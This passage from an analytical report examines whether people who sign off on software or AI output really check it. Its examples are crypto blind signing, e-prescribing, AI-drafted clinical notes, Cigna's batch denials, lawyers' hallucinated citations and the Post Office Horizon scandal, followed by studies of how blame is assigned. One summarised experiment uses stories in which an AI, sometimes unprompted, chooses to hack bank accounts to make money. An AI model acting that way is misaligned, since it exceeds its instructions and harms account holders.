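Unlike Stephan, who could have read his documents if he had been given the time, people who sign cryptocurrency transactions often can't read what they are signing. A transaction may be an instruction to a program on the blockchain, and the device that holds the signing key may show it only as a string of code or a hash. Users call this "blind signing". They have to trust the description on a separate website or app of what the transaction will do.

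In the wallet experiment in the first section, many ordinary users signed requests they should have refused. Professionals with a lot to lose can make the same mistake. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, one of the largest exchanges. Several authorized people had to approve transfers from the affected wallet. They believed they were signing a routine transfer between the exchange's own wallets, but the transaction gave the thieves control of the funds.

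The signatures were genuine, and the blockchain carried out the transaction exactly as signed. The system fully met the standard of key-holder non-repudiation, even though the signers had not agreed to what the transaction did. No bank can reverse a blockchain payment, so Bybit covered its customers' losses, partly with emergency loans.

Stronger incentives to inspect, such as harsher punishment, would have done little here. If the screen shows a harmless transfer and the signing device shows unreadable code, a signer who checks both has almost no chance of catching the harm.

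Signers who all rely on the same false display are likely to be deceived together, so adding more signers gives almost no extra protection against the deception. Requiring several signatures is still worthwhile because it protects a company against one stolen key or one dishonest employee.

Many wallet users also sign permissions that let a program withdraw their funds later. These permissions are effectively mandates, and they often have no upper limit or expiry date. A user who signs one to make a single small purchase may leave the program able to empty the account months later.

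European payment law requires providers to protect what the customer sees, so it guards against false displays better than many wallets do. Companies that sign for AI agents could apply the same principle to large payments. One approver would check the request on separate equipment, using software that reads the exact data to be signed. The approver would then compare the payee and amount with the original invoice, and refuse to sign anything the software couldn't translate.

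## Doctors and lawyers who sign what software drafted

Doctors and lawyers can lose their licences over what they sign, and software drafts a growing share of it. Medicine and law are therefore good places to look for evidence on whether personal responsibility makes people check an AI system's work.

### What a doctor's signature means

A doctor who signs an order for a drug or a test authorizes other staff to carry it out. A doctor who signs a radiology report adopts its findings as their own, and one who signs a clinic note confirms that it is a fair account of the visit. In most medical software, doctors sign by clicking a button after logging in. The record then shows whose account approved the text, and people assume that the account's owner read it.

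*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 11 of which concerned administrative work such as notes and billing codes. In all 11, a professional had to review and sign what the AI system produced. The paper also found that researchers often discuss accountability but rarely test it. According to *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), British regulators don't treat software that summarizes a consultation as a medical device if a clinician reviews the summary. The exemption therefore depends on a review that may go unmeasured.

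### Signing for controlled drugs

The closest existing system to signed authorizations for AI agents is probably the one American doctors use to prescribe controlled substances electronically. The law restricts these drugs, which include opioids, because people may misuse them. *Electronic Prescriptions* (2010), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the procedure.

Before signing electronic prescriptions for controlled substances, a doctor must prove their identity to a federally approved company or, in a hospital, to an office that checks their photo ID and licence. The Drug Enforcement Administration, which enforces the rules, calls this step "critical" in its *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances (EPCS) Q&A* (2023). Two people must then act together to give the doctor access to the signing function.

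An assistant may type in the prescription, but only the doctor may sign it. The screen must show the patient's name, the drug, the dose, the quantity and the directions, and the doctor must mark the prescription as ready. If anyone then changes these details, the doctor must review the prescription again. While the details are still on the screen, the doctor signs with two of three things: a password, a fingerprint or other biometric, and a separate physical device. A biometric reader may accept no more than one impostor in 1,000. Any change to the prescription after signing cancels it.

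A doctor can sign several prescriptions at once only if they are all for the same patient and the doctor has marked each one as ready.

Doctors may sign with a personal key, but usually they provide a password and fingerprint, and the software signs with its own key. The software's signature then proves that it recorded the doctor's approval. Similarly, when an agent's provider signs for a user under AP2, the signature proves that the provider recorded the user's approval.

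These rules should make forgery much harder. A forger needs two of the doctor's credentials to issue an electronic prescription, but only a stolen pad and a pen to write a paper one. The software also sends each doctor a monthly log of the prescriptions issued in their name. Doctors who find one they didn't sign must report it within one business day. To measure how much forgery the rules have prevented, researchers would need to count forged prescriptions before and after doctors adopted the system, and compare the change with that among doctors who still used paper.

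Even a large fall in forgery wouldn't show that doctors prescribe more wisely, because a doctor who prescribes too many opioids can pass every one of these checks. To show better judgment, a study would have to examine the prescriptions themselves, for example to see whether doctors who switched to the system began to catch more wrong doses entered by assistants. Under the rules, doctors have the same duty to judge a prescription as they had on paper, and a doctor who signs an unlawful one is responsible for it even if an assistant entered it.

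The rules also discourage doctors from lending their signatures. A doctor who shares a signing device can lose their registration to prescribe controlled drugs, and one who is slow to report a lost device may be held responsible for whatever someone else prescribes with it. An employer could adopt both rules for staff who sign on behalf of AI agents.

### Errors in AI-drafted notes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinic note for the doctor to sign. Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for errors, and then two AI reviewers, one of them the same model, tried to refute each important one. After this review, 31.3% of the notes had at least one confirmed error. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. Other notes recorded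 a planned heart tracing as done, or a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions.

No doctor edited these notes, so the figure shows how much there is for doctors to catch, not how much they miss. It also depends heavily on what counts as an error. In a sample of the notes, the share with a confirmed error ranged from 28% to 97% as the researchers changed the standard.

Human review can remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those figures cover human review in general, not just what the doctor caught before signing. Older speech-recognition software also tended to make visible mistakes, such as a wrong word in a sentence. AI scribes write fluently, and some of their errors are omissions, which a doctor can notice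 only by remembering what the patient said.

Fox and colleagues describe a study by a scribe company in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI-written notes, while clinicians working without help found them in 6.2% of the same notes. Either the clinicians missed many errors or the software was too strict. In Fox's own study, a doctor on the research team confirmed 20 of 21 errors that the AI reviewers had upheld, and an outside clinician confirmed all 12 in another sample. This suggests that clinicians recognize most of these errors when someone points them out but miss them when reading unaided. But in another study, ten clinicians agreed only modestly on whether flagged errors were genuine, so some of the gap may come from disagreement about what counts as an error.

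Careful review takes time. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, which would be an hour and a half a day for a doctor with 20 patients. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes, about 240 each. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians formally evaluated 356 of these notes and found accidental omissions in 18% of those. The doctors were judging notes of their own consultations, so they would not have counted anything they had forgotten.

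In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, junior doctors who had seen AI notes in a simulation expected to be personally responsible for reviewing and approving every one. "You need to go back and review everything before it can be used," one said. They had not yet used the software on a busy ward, where they may not keep reviewing every note.

Fox and colleagues found that most of the serious errors fell into a few categories, including allergies and medication, examinations that never happened, and plans recorded as completed. They recommend that doctors read those parts of a note most closely. A company that uses an AI agent could similarly find out which details the agent most often gets wrong and put them at the top of the approval screen.

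### Errors in AI-drafted replies to patients

Doctors also receive AI drafts of replies to patients' messages. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* reports that primary care physicians typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, or 36 seconds each. At that pace, a doctor can't check much of a draft against the patient's records.

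The drafts need checking. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians found at least one error in 57 of 100 drafts, mostly in clinical reasoning. Two automated reviewers found errors in 43 and 36. With notes, by contrast, software flagged more than clinicians did, possibly because judging a reply takes medical knowledge, while checking a note means carefully comparing it with everything said in the consultation. The physicians who reviewed the replies had been asked to look for errors, however, and weren't trying to clear an inbox.

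Doctors often discard or edit the replies that software drafts for them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in pilot projects edited nearly every draft they sent. Many felt that the drafts reduced their workload, but measurements of time saved were inconsistent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations, reports that correcting a draft may take longer than writing a reply from scratch.

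These doctors look much more selective than the Claude Code users who approved 97% of prompts, but rejecting a draft is easy for them because they can type two sentences of their own instead. Someone who refuses an agent's payment still has to deal with the unpaid invoice. Editing a draft also doesn't prove that the doctor checked it carefully, since a doctor might soften the greeting and miss a wrong dose.

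### Three physicians who checked everything

The best evidence that responsible professionals check software's drafts comes from a small study of reports for people with chronic diseases. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a system that drafts a report on how well a patient is following their treatment. It puts charts of the patient's data beside the sentences they support, so a physician can check each claim without leaving the page.

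Three physicians reviewed 24 draft reports and changed an estimated 8.3% of the text. They raised one minor concern and found nothing that endangered a patient. They rated the drafts 4.86 out of 10 on average, where 5 meant as good as their usual practice. Yet their average rating for whether the system saved time and effort was 4.79, which was not significantly different from 5.

Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox". The drafts were good enough to send with few changes, but the physicians felt responsible for the result, so they checked everything, which used up the time the drafts might have saved. If that's right, personal responsibility produced the careful review that supporters of signed authorizations hope for, but the company that bought the software to save time saved little.

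The study is too small and too loosely controlled to establish this. The researchers asked about time saved but didn't publish timings. The 24 ratings came from three physicians, whose averages for time saved were 4.00, 5.00 and 5.38, so a fourth physician could have changed the result. The study also had no comparison group of physicians who weren't answerable for the reports. The physicians may have read everything because they were testing new software, or because 22 of the 24 cases were urgent or needed attention.

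The study didn't include planted errors either, so three people could have reported one minor concern whether they read every word or skimmed. A follow-up could put a wrong blood-pressure reading in some drafts, time the reviews, and tell half the physicians that a colleague would sign the final version.

Even so, the result fits the inspection model from earlier. The physicians had only about eight reports each, and a report normally takes more than 15 minutes to write by hand, so they had time to review each one thoroughly. They also had reason to, because a mistake could put someone in hospital. The same people might behave very differently if they had thousands of low-value items to sign.

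### Signing 60,000 denials a month

Many US states require a health insurer to have one of its doctors review a claim before denying it on medical grounds. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At two minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken about 10,000 hours instead of about 100.

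Cigna's system, called PxDx, compares the code for a test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis code. If they don't match, it sends the claim to a doctor to deny. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed these denials electronically in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. According to an internal spreadsheet, one doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month. That is roughly six times as many documents as GMAC's Jeffrey Stephan signed per month in the robo-signing scandal.

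One of those claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, himself a physician, appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no documented history of vitamin D deficiency, the condition the test was meant to detect. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer ruled that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

Cigna calls the report misleading. The company describes PxDx as simple code-matching software that uses no artificial intelligence, covers about 50 low-cost procedures, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it examines. Patients have already had the treatment, most owe nothing extra after a denial, and their doctors can resubmit the claim with a corrected code. Cigna also says that its medical directors review the claims where the codes don't match and have no incentive to deny them.

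Some of this is a reasonable defence of the software. If the 300,000 denials were the 6% of claims that didn't pass, PxDx would have paid nearly five million others without delay, and many of the denials were probably correct under Cigna's policies. But this defence doesn't explain what the doctors' signatures were for. No doctor needs to sign if matching codes is enough to decide a claim, and 1.2 seconds is too short for a doctor to exercise judgment when the decision requires it.

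The doctors had little reason to slow down. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, and it held its doctors accountable for speed by sending them a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared. It's hard to know how many denials a proper review would have reversed. Cigna uses a different process to decide on treatment in advance for people on its Medicare Advantage plans. In that process, patients appealed about a fifth of denials and won about 80% of those appeals. ProPublica reported these figures, which a congressional committee chair cited when the committee asked Cigna for documents. People tend to appeal the denials most likely to be wrong, so the reversal rate for all denials would be lower.

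Patients sued Cigna in 2023. The company argued that its process met the terms of their health plans because doctors used the software. In March 2025, the judge rejected the idea that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", as Courthouse News reported. This is the most direct ruling so far on whether a bare click can count as a professional's decision, but the judge based it on the wording of the plans and had to assume at that stage that most of the patients' allegations were true. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) also removed three of the six plaintiffs from the claims about PxDx, because the evidence showed that Cigna hadn't used it on them. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), they were still taking depositions in August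 2026, and the court had scheduled the trial for November 2027.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every written motion and similar paper. By filing it, the lawyer certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or make a serious case for changing the law, and that its factual claims are supported by evidence or are likely to be. Before certifying this, the lawyer must make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

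A lawyer who signs a court filing without checking it violates Rule 11. A judge can fine the lawyer or order them to pay the other side's costs, and the lawyer's firm normally shares the responsibility. Company executives who certify their accounts without checking them may escape punishment.

AI models have made this duty easy to break because they sometimes invent, or "hallucinate", court decisions that sound real. The first well-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, which is listed in Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. A New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a court filing, and a colleague signed it without checking the cases, several of which didn't exist. In June 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000.

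More signatures don't necessarily help. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a 2025 case in Wyoming, three lawyers' signatures appeared on a motion full of invented cases. The judge fined the lawyer who had used AI $3,000 and revoked his permission to appear in the case. The judge also fined the other two, who hadn't read the motion, $1,000 each. Other lawyers aren't penalized. Charlotin lists no sanction in a Maryland case from January 2026 in which a lawyer's filing contained a fabricated decision.

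Even a $5,000 fine should be enough to make checking worthwhile. Suppose a lawyer's AI tool invents one citation in 100, a brief contains 20 citations, and the other side notices an invented one half the time. The brief has about an 18% chance of containing at least one invented citation, so a lawyer who doesn't check faces an average fine of about $455. An hour spent looking up the citations might cost $300. Lawyers who don't check have probably underestimated how often the tool is wrong. The lawyer who used ChatGPT in *Mata* told the court he hadn't known it could make up cases.

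That excuse is harder to believe now, but some lawyers may still trust specialist products that search real legal databases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% even in these products. It also describes a change to one state's court rules that requires filings to include a verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". GMAC's signers didn't check even though the wording they signed was specific, but lawyers sign far fewer documents and can look up a citation in a minute or two, so the new rule has a better chance of changing what they do.

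### Two thousand cases of invented citations

Charlotin's database has grown quickly. In about May 2025, The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases in 12 countries. By late December, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712, about 90% of them decided that year. TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reported 1,545 on 4 June 2026, and the software company Vaquill (2026) reported 2,184 on 10 October, 1,492 of them in the US.

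The database counts court decisions that mention the problem, so a rising count doesn't show that lawyers' signatures are failing at a higher rate. The count can rise for other reasons, such as more lawyers using AI. Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted documents one year and courts catch 100 with invented citations, and the next year they file a million and courts catch 700. The number of cases would rise sevenfold, while the rate would fall from 0.10% to 0.07%.

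Courts and opposing lawyers have also become better at finding invented citations. Judges now expect them, and Charlotin offers software that checks references automatically. If lawyers filed 1,000 faulty documents every year and the share that courts caught rose from 10% to 50%, the yearly count would grow from 100 to 500 even if no lawyer became more careless.

Growth has also levelled off, with the database gaining about 5.3 cases a day between late December and early June and about 5.0 a day from then until October. If lawyers' use of AI kept growing, the share of AI-assisted filings that ended up in the database may have fallen. The dates are when Charlotin added cases, not when lawyers filed the documents, so small changes in the pace don't mean much.

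Many of the people in the database aren't lawyers. Some represent themselves, and they also have to sign their filings but have no licence to lose. Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society left them out of its study to look only at US lawyers, and warned that its sample was out of date almost immediately.

Nobody knows how many lawyers used AI, checked every citation and filed a sound document, because the database doesn't include those filings. So the count can't show that signatures work, either. It does show that some lawyers won't spend an hour looking up citations, even when they sign the filing personally, have a legal duty to inquire and are risking their careers.

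A random sample would give a much better answer. Researchers could take 5,000 signed filings from each year since 2020, check whether every cited case exists, and compare the error rates. Filings from before ChatGPT would show how often lawyers got citations wrong without AI. Researchers could also compare filings under the new state rule with those from a neighbouring state to see whether the rule's more specific promise helps.

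### Why some signatures get more attention

| What the professional signs | Volume for one signer | How to check it | Who might notice an error | What the signer risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled-drug prescription | One patient at a time | Compare the screen with the patient's needs | The pharmacist or the patient | Registration to prescribe these drugs |
| AI-drafted note | About 240 in two months in one pilot | Remember the consultation, and edit for several minutes | The patient or a later doctor, possibly years afterwards | A malpractice claim if the error causes harm |
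| AI-drafted reply | Some of about 150 messages a day | Read the patient's records | The patient, if the advice seems wrong | A malpractice claim if the error causes harm |
| Batch of insurance denials | Up to 60,000 a month | Open each patient's file | The few patients who appeal | Little, as far as the public record shows |
| Court filing | Far fewer | Look up each citation | The opposing lawyer and the judge | A fine, removal from the case or professional discipline |

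Cigna's doctors spent about a second on each item, while Zhang's physicians apparently read everything. Both groups were physicians signing under their own names, so the difference is more likely due to the number of items, the effort of checking each one and the chance that anyone would notice a mistake than to the signature.

Lawyers can check AI drafts more easily than doctors can. It takes a lawyer about a minute to find out whether a citation is real. A doctor reading an AI-drafted note often has only their own memory to compare it with, and in the mammogram experiment described earlier, even experienced radiologists followed wrong advice when the evidence was in front of them. Lawyers' mistakes are also more public, because a judge can name them in a written decision, while an error in a clinic note may stay in a patient's record for years.

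Above all, a lawyer has an opponent who gains from finding mistakes in what the lawyer signed. Most people who approve an AI agent's actions have no such opponent. If a company's agent pays a print shop twice, the shop has no reason to complain, and the company may never find out. A company could create an opponent by paying an auditor for each bad approval the auditor finds. It could also ask the auditor to check refusals, so that signers don't protect themselves by blocking everything.

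## Who is blamed after a person has signed

When an agent causes harm, the company can question the person who signed the authorization. Signatures can also protect people who approved nothing. If an agent pays a thief €9,000 and the log contains no approval from the clerk who usually handles payments, the log is evidence that the clerk didn't approve the payment, provided the agent couldn't have paid without leaving a record.

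But people whose names are in a log can also be blamed for what was mostly the fault of others. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system takes the blame, even with little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the companies behind it.

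*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to people who supervise AI. If a medical chatbot recommends a harmful drug, people may blame the nurse who failed to catch the error. The paper also cites Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot hadn't malfunctioned in any way that its certification process recognized, so only the pilots were left to blame.

Someone in a crumple zone may still be at fault. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, although federal investigators also criticized the company's safety practices. Elish's argument is about whether people blame operators in proportion to their control.

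### How people divide blame between a human and an AI

For *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) told 250 people about a car that drives itself for a long time and then suddenly asks the driver to take over. The driver fails to do so, and the car crashes. The driver had been watching the road in one version, and using the car's entertainment system or daydreaming in the others.

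Participants understood that distraction made it harder to prevent the crash. On a 100-point scale, they rated a distracted driver's awareness about 31 points lower than an attentive driver's, and thought the distracted driver was less able to take over. But participants who thought the driver was less able to avoid the crash didn't blame the driver significantly less. They held the car about 65 points less responsible than the driver, and its manufacturer about 56 points less.

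This fits Elish's argument well, though participants may have blamed drivers for neglecting their duty to watch the road, whether or not watching would have helped. Participants blamed drivers who daydreamed about as much as drivers who chose to read the news. People might blame an approver whose attention failed after two hundred requests as much as one who never tried to read them.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with about 1,800 people, that compared a bank employee who works with an AI system to one who works with another person. In each scenario, the pair makes a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, and nothing indicates which of them caused it. Participants rated the employee's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI, even when they had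 to imagine being the employee. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to people seeing an AI as less free to choose its actions.

Other experiments have found that people blame humans less when AI is involved. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* gave 300 people different versions of a legal decision. As the AI's role grew, the average responsibility they assigned to the human fell from 5.6 to 3.9 out of 7, and the AI's rose from 2.0 to 4.8. *Intelligence brings responsibility* found that people held a driver less responsible for a crash if an AI assistant was active.

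These results are compatible with Nyilasy's because they come from a different comparison. An AI that does part of the work seems to take some blame off the human, but less than a human colleague would. If so, someone who approves a bad payment that an AI agent prepared might get less blame than if they had prepared it themselves, but more than if a colleague had.

Blame also depends on what the person asked for. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave about 160 people one of three stories in which an AI steals money by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated how much blame the user and the AI each deserved, out of 100.

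| What the user told the AI | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| To make money by hacking bank accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| To make money | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Nothing of the kind, as the AI chose both the goal and the method | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Nobody in these stories signed anything, but the results suggest that a per-action approval could attract more blame than a mandate. Someone who signs a request to send a particular file looks like the person who ordered it, even if the screen hid the file's contents. A vague mandate is more like the instruction to "make money". The last row also supports Elish, since people substantially blamed the user for a theft the user hadn't asked for in any form.

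Signing may also make someone look like a supervisor. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, people thought a supervisor deserved more punishment when the AI was supervised than when it was fully autonomous.

Whom investigators blame can depend on what else they know. When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story, people saw the user as less of a cause. In the three studies in *Who's to Blame?*, with 628 people, Meier, Wylie and Laham found that participants blamed whoever had broken a rule, human or machine, and that blaming one reduced blame for the other. A log that contains only the signer's name could therefore lead investigators to blame the signer too much. Recording who built the agent, who set its instructions and what the approval screen showed would give them other explanations to consider.

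### Measuring how much the person contributed

To judge whether blame is excessive, researchers need some measure of what the person contributed. Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, use a formula from information theory:

Responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

X is what the person does and Y is what the system advises. H(X) is the uncertainty about the person's choice, in bits, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the advice. If the person always follows the advice, no uncertainty remains and their responsibility is zero. Suppose a system advises "pay" for half the invoices and "hold" for the other half, and the reviewer follows each kind of advice 90% of the time. Then H(X) is 1 bit and H(X | Y) is 0.47 bits, so the reviewer's responsibility is 47%.

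Douer and Meyer tested the measure on 30 pairs of engineering students. One student in each pair, the actor, judged whether items were defective from the height of a rectangle on a screen. Defective items tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped. A red or green light gave advice. The actor judged 100 items with a light about as accurate as the actor (both had a d′ of 1) and 100 with a much more accurate light (a d′ of 2.3). The other student sat behind the actor and watched.

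| | Light as good as the actor | Much better light |
|---|---|---|
| Actor's responsibility with ideal use of the light | 69% | 12% |
| Actor's measured responsibility | 81% | 49% |
| Actors' rating of their own responsibility, out of 7 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observers' rating of the actor's responsibility, out of 7 | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Observers realized that the actor had less to contribute with the better light, but they adjusted their ratings less than the actors did. Douer and Meyer warn that managers may similarly blame employees who were right to trust a system. They report that in *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a study of a factory control room, managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the measure justified.

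The laboratory evidence for this is modest. The observers' rating was only 0.6 points above the actors' own with the better light, and slightly below it with the weaker one. The actors also overruled the better light far more often than they should have, so the observers had some reason to hold them responsible.

The measure also has limits. It counts independence regardless of how good the reviewer's judgment is, so a reviewer who ignored the advice and tossed a coin would score 100%. It also needs advice that varies. If an agent only ever asks for permission to pay, its request doesn't help predict the reviewer's choice, so even a reviewer who refuses one invoice in a hundred at random would score 100%.

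People who have no real choice seem to feel less responsible. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone. In each emergency, an AI system let them choose from six, four, two or one of six possible actions. On the last flight, every action led to a crash. People with one action available felt less responsible for the crash than the others, while people with two felt about as responsible as those with six. People with one action could also have rejected it, but they did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. An employee who can't realistically press "refuse" may feel just as powerless, and Beckers' results suggest that outsiders would make little allowance for that.

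### What mock juries think of doctors who overrule AI

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked US adults to imagine judging a doctor who had consulted an AI system about a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, the doctor either followed or overruled the advice, and the patient was harmed. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the US and Germany. They also asked German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

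The table gives average ratings from 1 to 7, with higher numbers for decisions that seemed more reasonable.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, followed | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose, overruled | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Unusual dose, followed | 5.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Unusual dose, overruled | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

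Doctors who overruled standard advice got the lowest average rating from every group. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, following or overruling it made little difference to the rating. In the US, the penalty for overruling standard advice fell from 1.9 points to 0.7 between the two studies, so it may not be stable. Hindsight probably affected the ratings too, because every patient came to harm, and a doctor who overruled the AI had therefore rejected advice that looked right afterwards.

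Radiologists face a similar risk. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, they were more likely to find the radiologist liable if an AI had detected the problem, but telling them the AI's error rates reduced this effect.

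AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a follow-up with nearly 300 mock jurors. They sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice, once without the AI and once with it, than when the radiologist had read it only after the AI flagged it. The radiologist missed the same brain bleed in both versions, so the jurors seem to have given credit for a careful procedure.

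These results suggest that people who sign payments are usually safer legally if they agree with the AI, which gives them an incentive to approve whatever it recommends. If an automated check flags a payment and the signer approves it anyway, the log will contain strong evidence against them, so the company should also record how often the check raises false alarms. For large payments, it could have signers write down the payee and amount they expect before they see the agent's request. This might protect them from unfair blame and help them notice errors.

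These participants read short descriptions and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate together. None of the experiments varied whether the doctor had signed anything.

### The Post Office's signed accounts

In the British Post Office scandal, people had to sign for figures that a computer got wrong. The Post Office began introducing an accounting system called Horizon in 1999, supplied by a company that became part of Fujitsu. Most branches were run by sub-postmasters, self-employed people who had to sign off their branch's accounts at the end of each trading period. If Horizon showed more money than they had in the till, the Post Office expected them to pay the difference or accept it as a debt before starting the next period.

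Some of the shortfalls came from software faults. At a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, the screen froze while someone was recording a cash delivery. Each press of the Enter key recorded the delivery again, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

A sub-postmaster who couldn't pay might sign for cash that wasn't there to keep the branch open, which was a crime. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to false accounting over a shortfall of about £36,000. The Court of Appeal overturned her conviction in 2021. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon, many of which the Post Office had prosecuted itself. In 2024, the UK and Scottish parliaments passed laws to quash the remaining convictions.

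When sub-postmasters sued the Post Office, it argued that a signed branch statement was an agreed account, so a sub-postmaster who disputed a shortfall had to prove the mistake. The High Court rejected this argument in March 2019. That December, it found that faults in the Horizon accounting software could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

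If each entry had needed a signature from the key of whoever made it, an entry that Fujitsu staff made remotely couldn't have passed as the sub-postmaster's. Signatures alone wouldn't have stopped the repeated entries for cash deliveries, because the person at the branch did press Enter each time. A serial number that the system would accept only once could have stopped them.

A signature could not have made the monthly total correct, and a digital one might even have made a false account look more convincing in court. Sub-postmasters needed a way to dispute the figure when they signed, access to the data behind it, and someone willing to look for the same fault in other branches. An approval screen for an AI agent could likewise let people record "I could not check this" as a third option besides approving or refusing.

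### What a signature proves in court

The highest grade of electronic signature in EU law is the qualified electronic signature. It requires a certified signing device and a certificate from a supervised provider that has checked the signer's identity. Under the eIDAS regulation, it has the same legal effect as a handwritten signature. The regulation creates a presumption that data under a company's qualified electronic seal is unaltered and came from that company, but no equivalent presumption that a particular person made a qualified signature.

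National law determines who must prove that someone else used the signing key. Italian law presumes that the owner used the signing device unless the owner proves otherwise. German law treats a valid qualified signature as genuine unless the owner points to facts that raise serious doubts. Either requirement could be hard to meet for a principal whose agent used the key on her own computer and left no trace.

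Consumers have more protection when they dispute a payment. Under the EU's 2015 payment services directive, the bank must prove that it authenticated the payment. Its record that someone used the customer's credentials isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorized it. Businesses can agree to give up this protection, so if a thief used the company's key to pay a false printing bill, the result might depend on the company's contract with its bank.

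### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act addresses careless approval more directly. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable those people to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Companies that use such systems, called deployers, must assign competent people to oversee them.

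Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this division of duties doesn't match the causes of automation bias. The provider has to make people aware of the bias, but the deployer controls much of the working environment in which it occurs. The duty is also hard to enforce, because a court may need to know what the right decision was before it can find that an overseer was biased. Awareness may not help much either, since the student participants in Skitka's research followed wrong instructions from an aid they knew could make mistakes.

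*Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* (Madeira, Águas and colleagues, 2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the main duties for high-risk systems begin to apply, with a later date for AI in some regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed postponing these duties to as late as December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies can find the date that applies to them in the amended text. The high-risk category probably includes an agent that screens job applicants but not one that pays printing bills.

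### Who would pay for an agent's mistake

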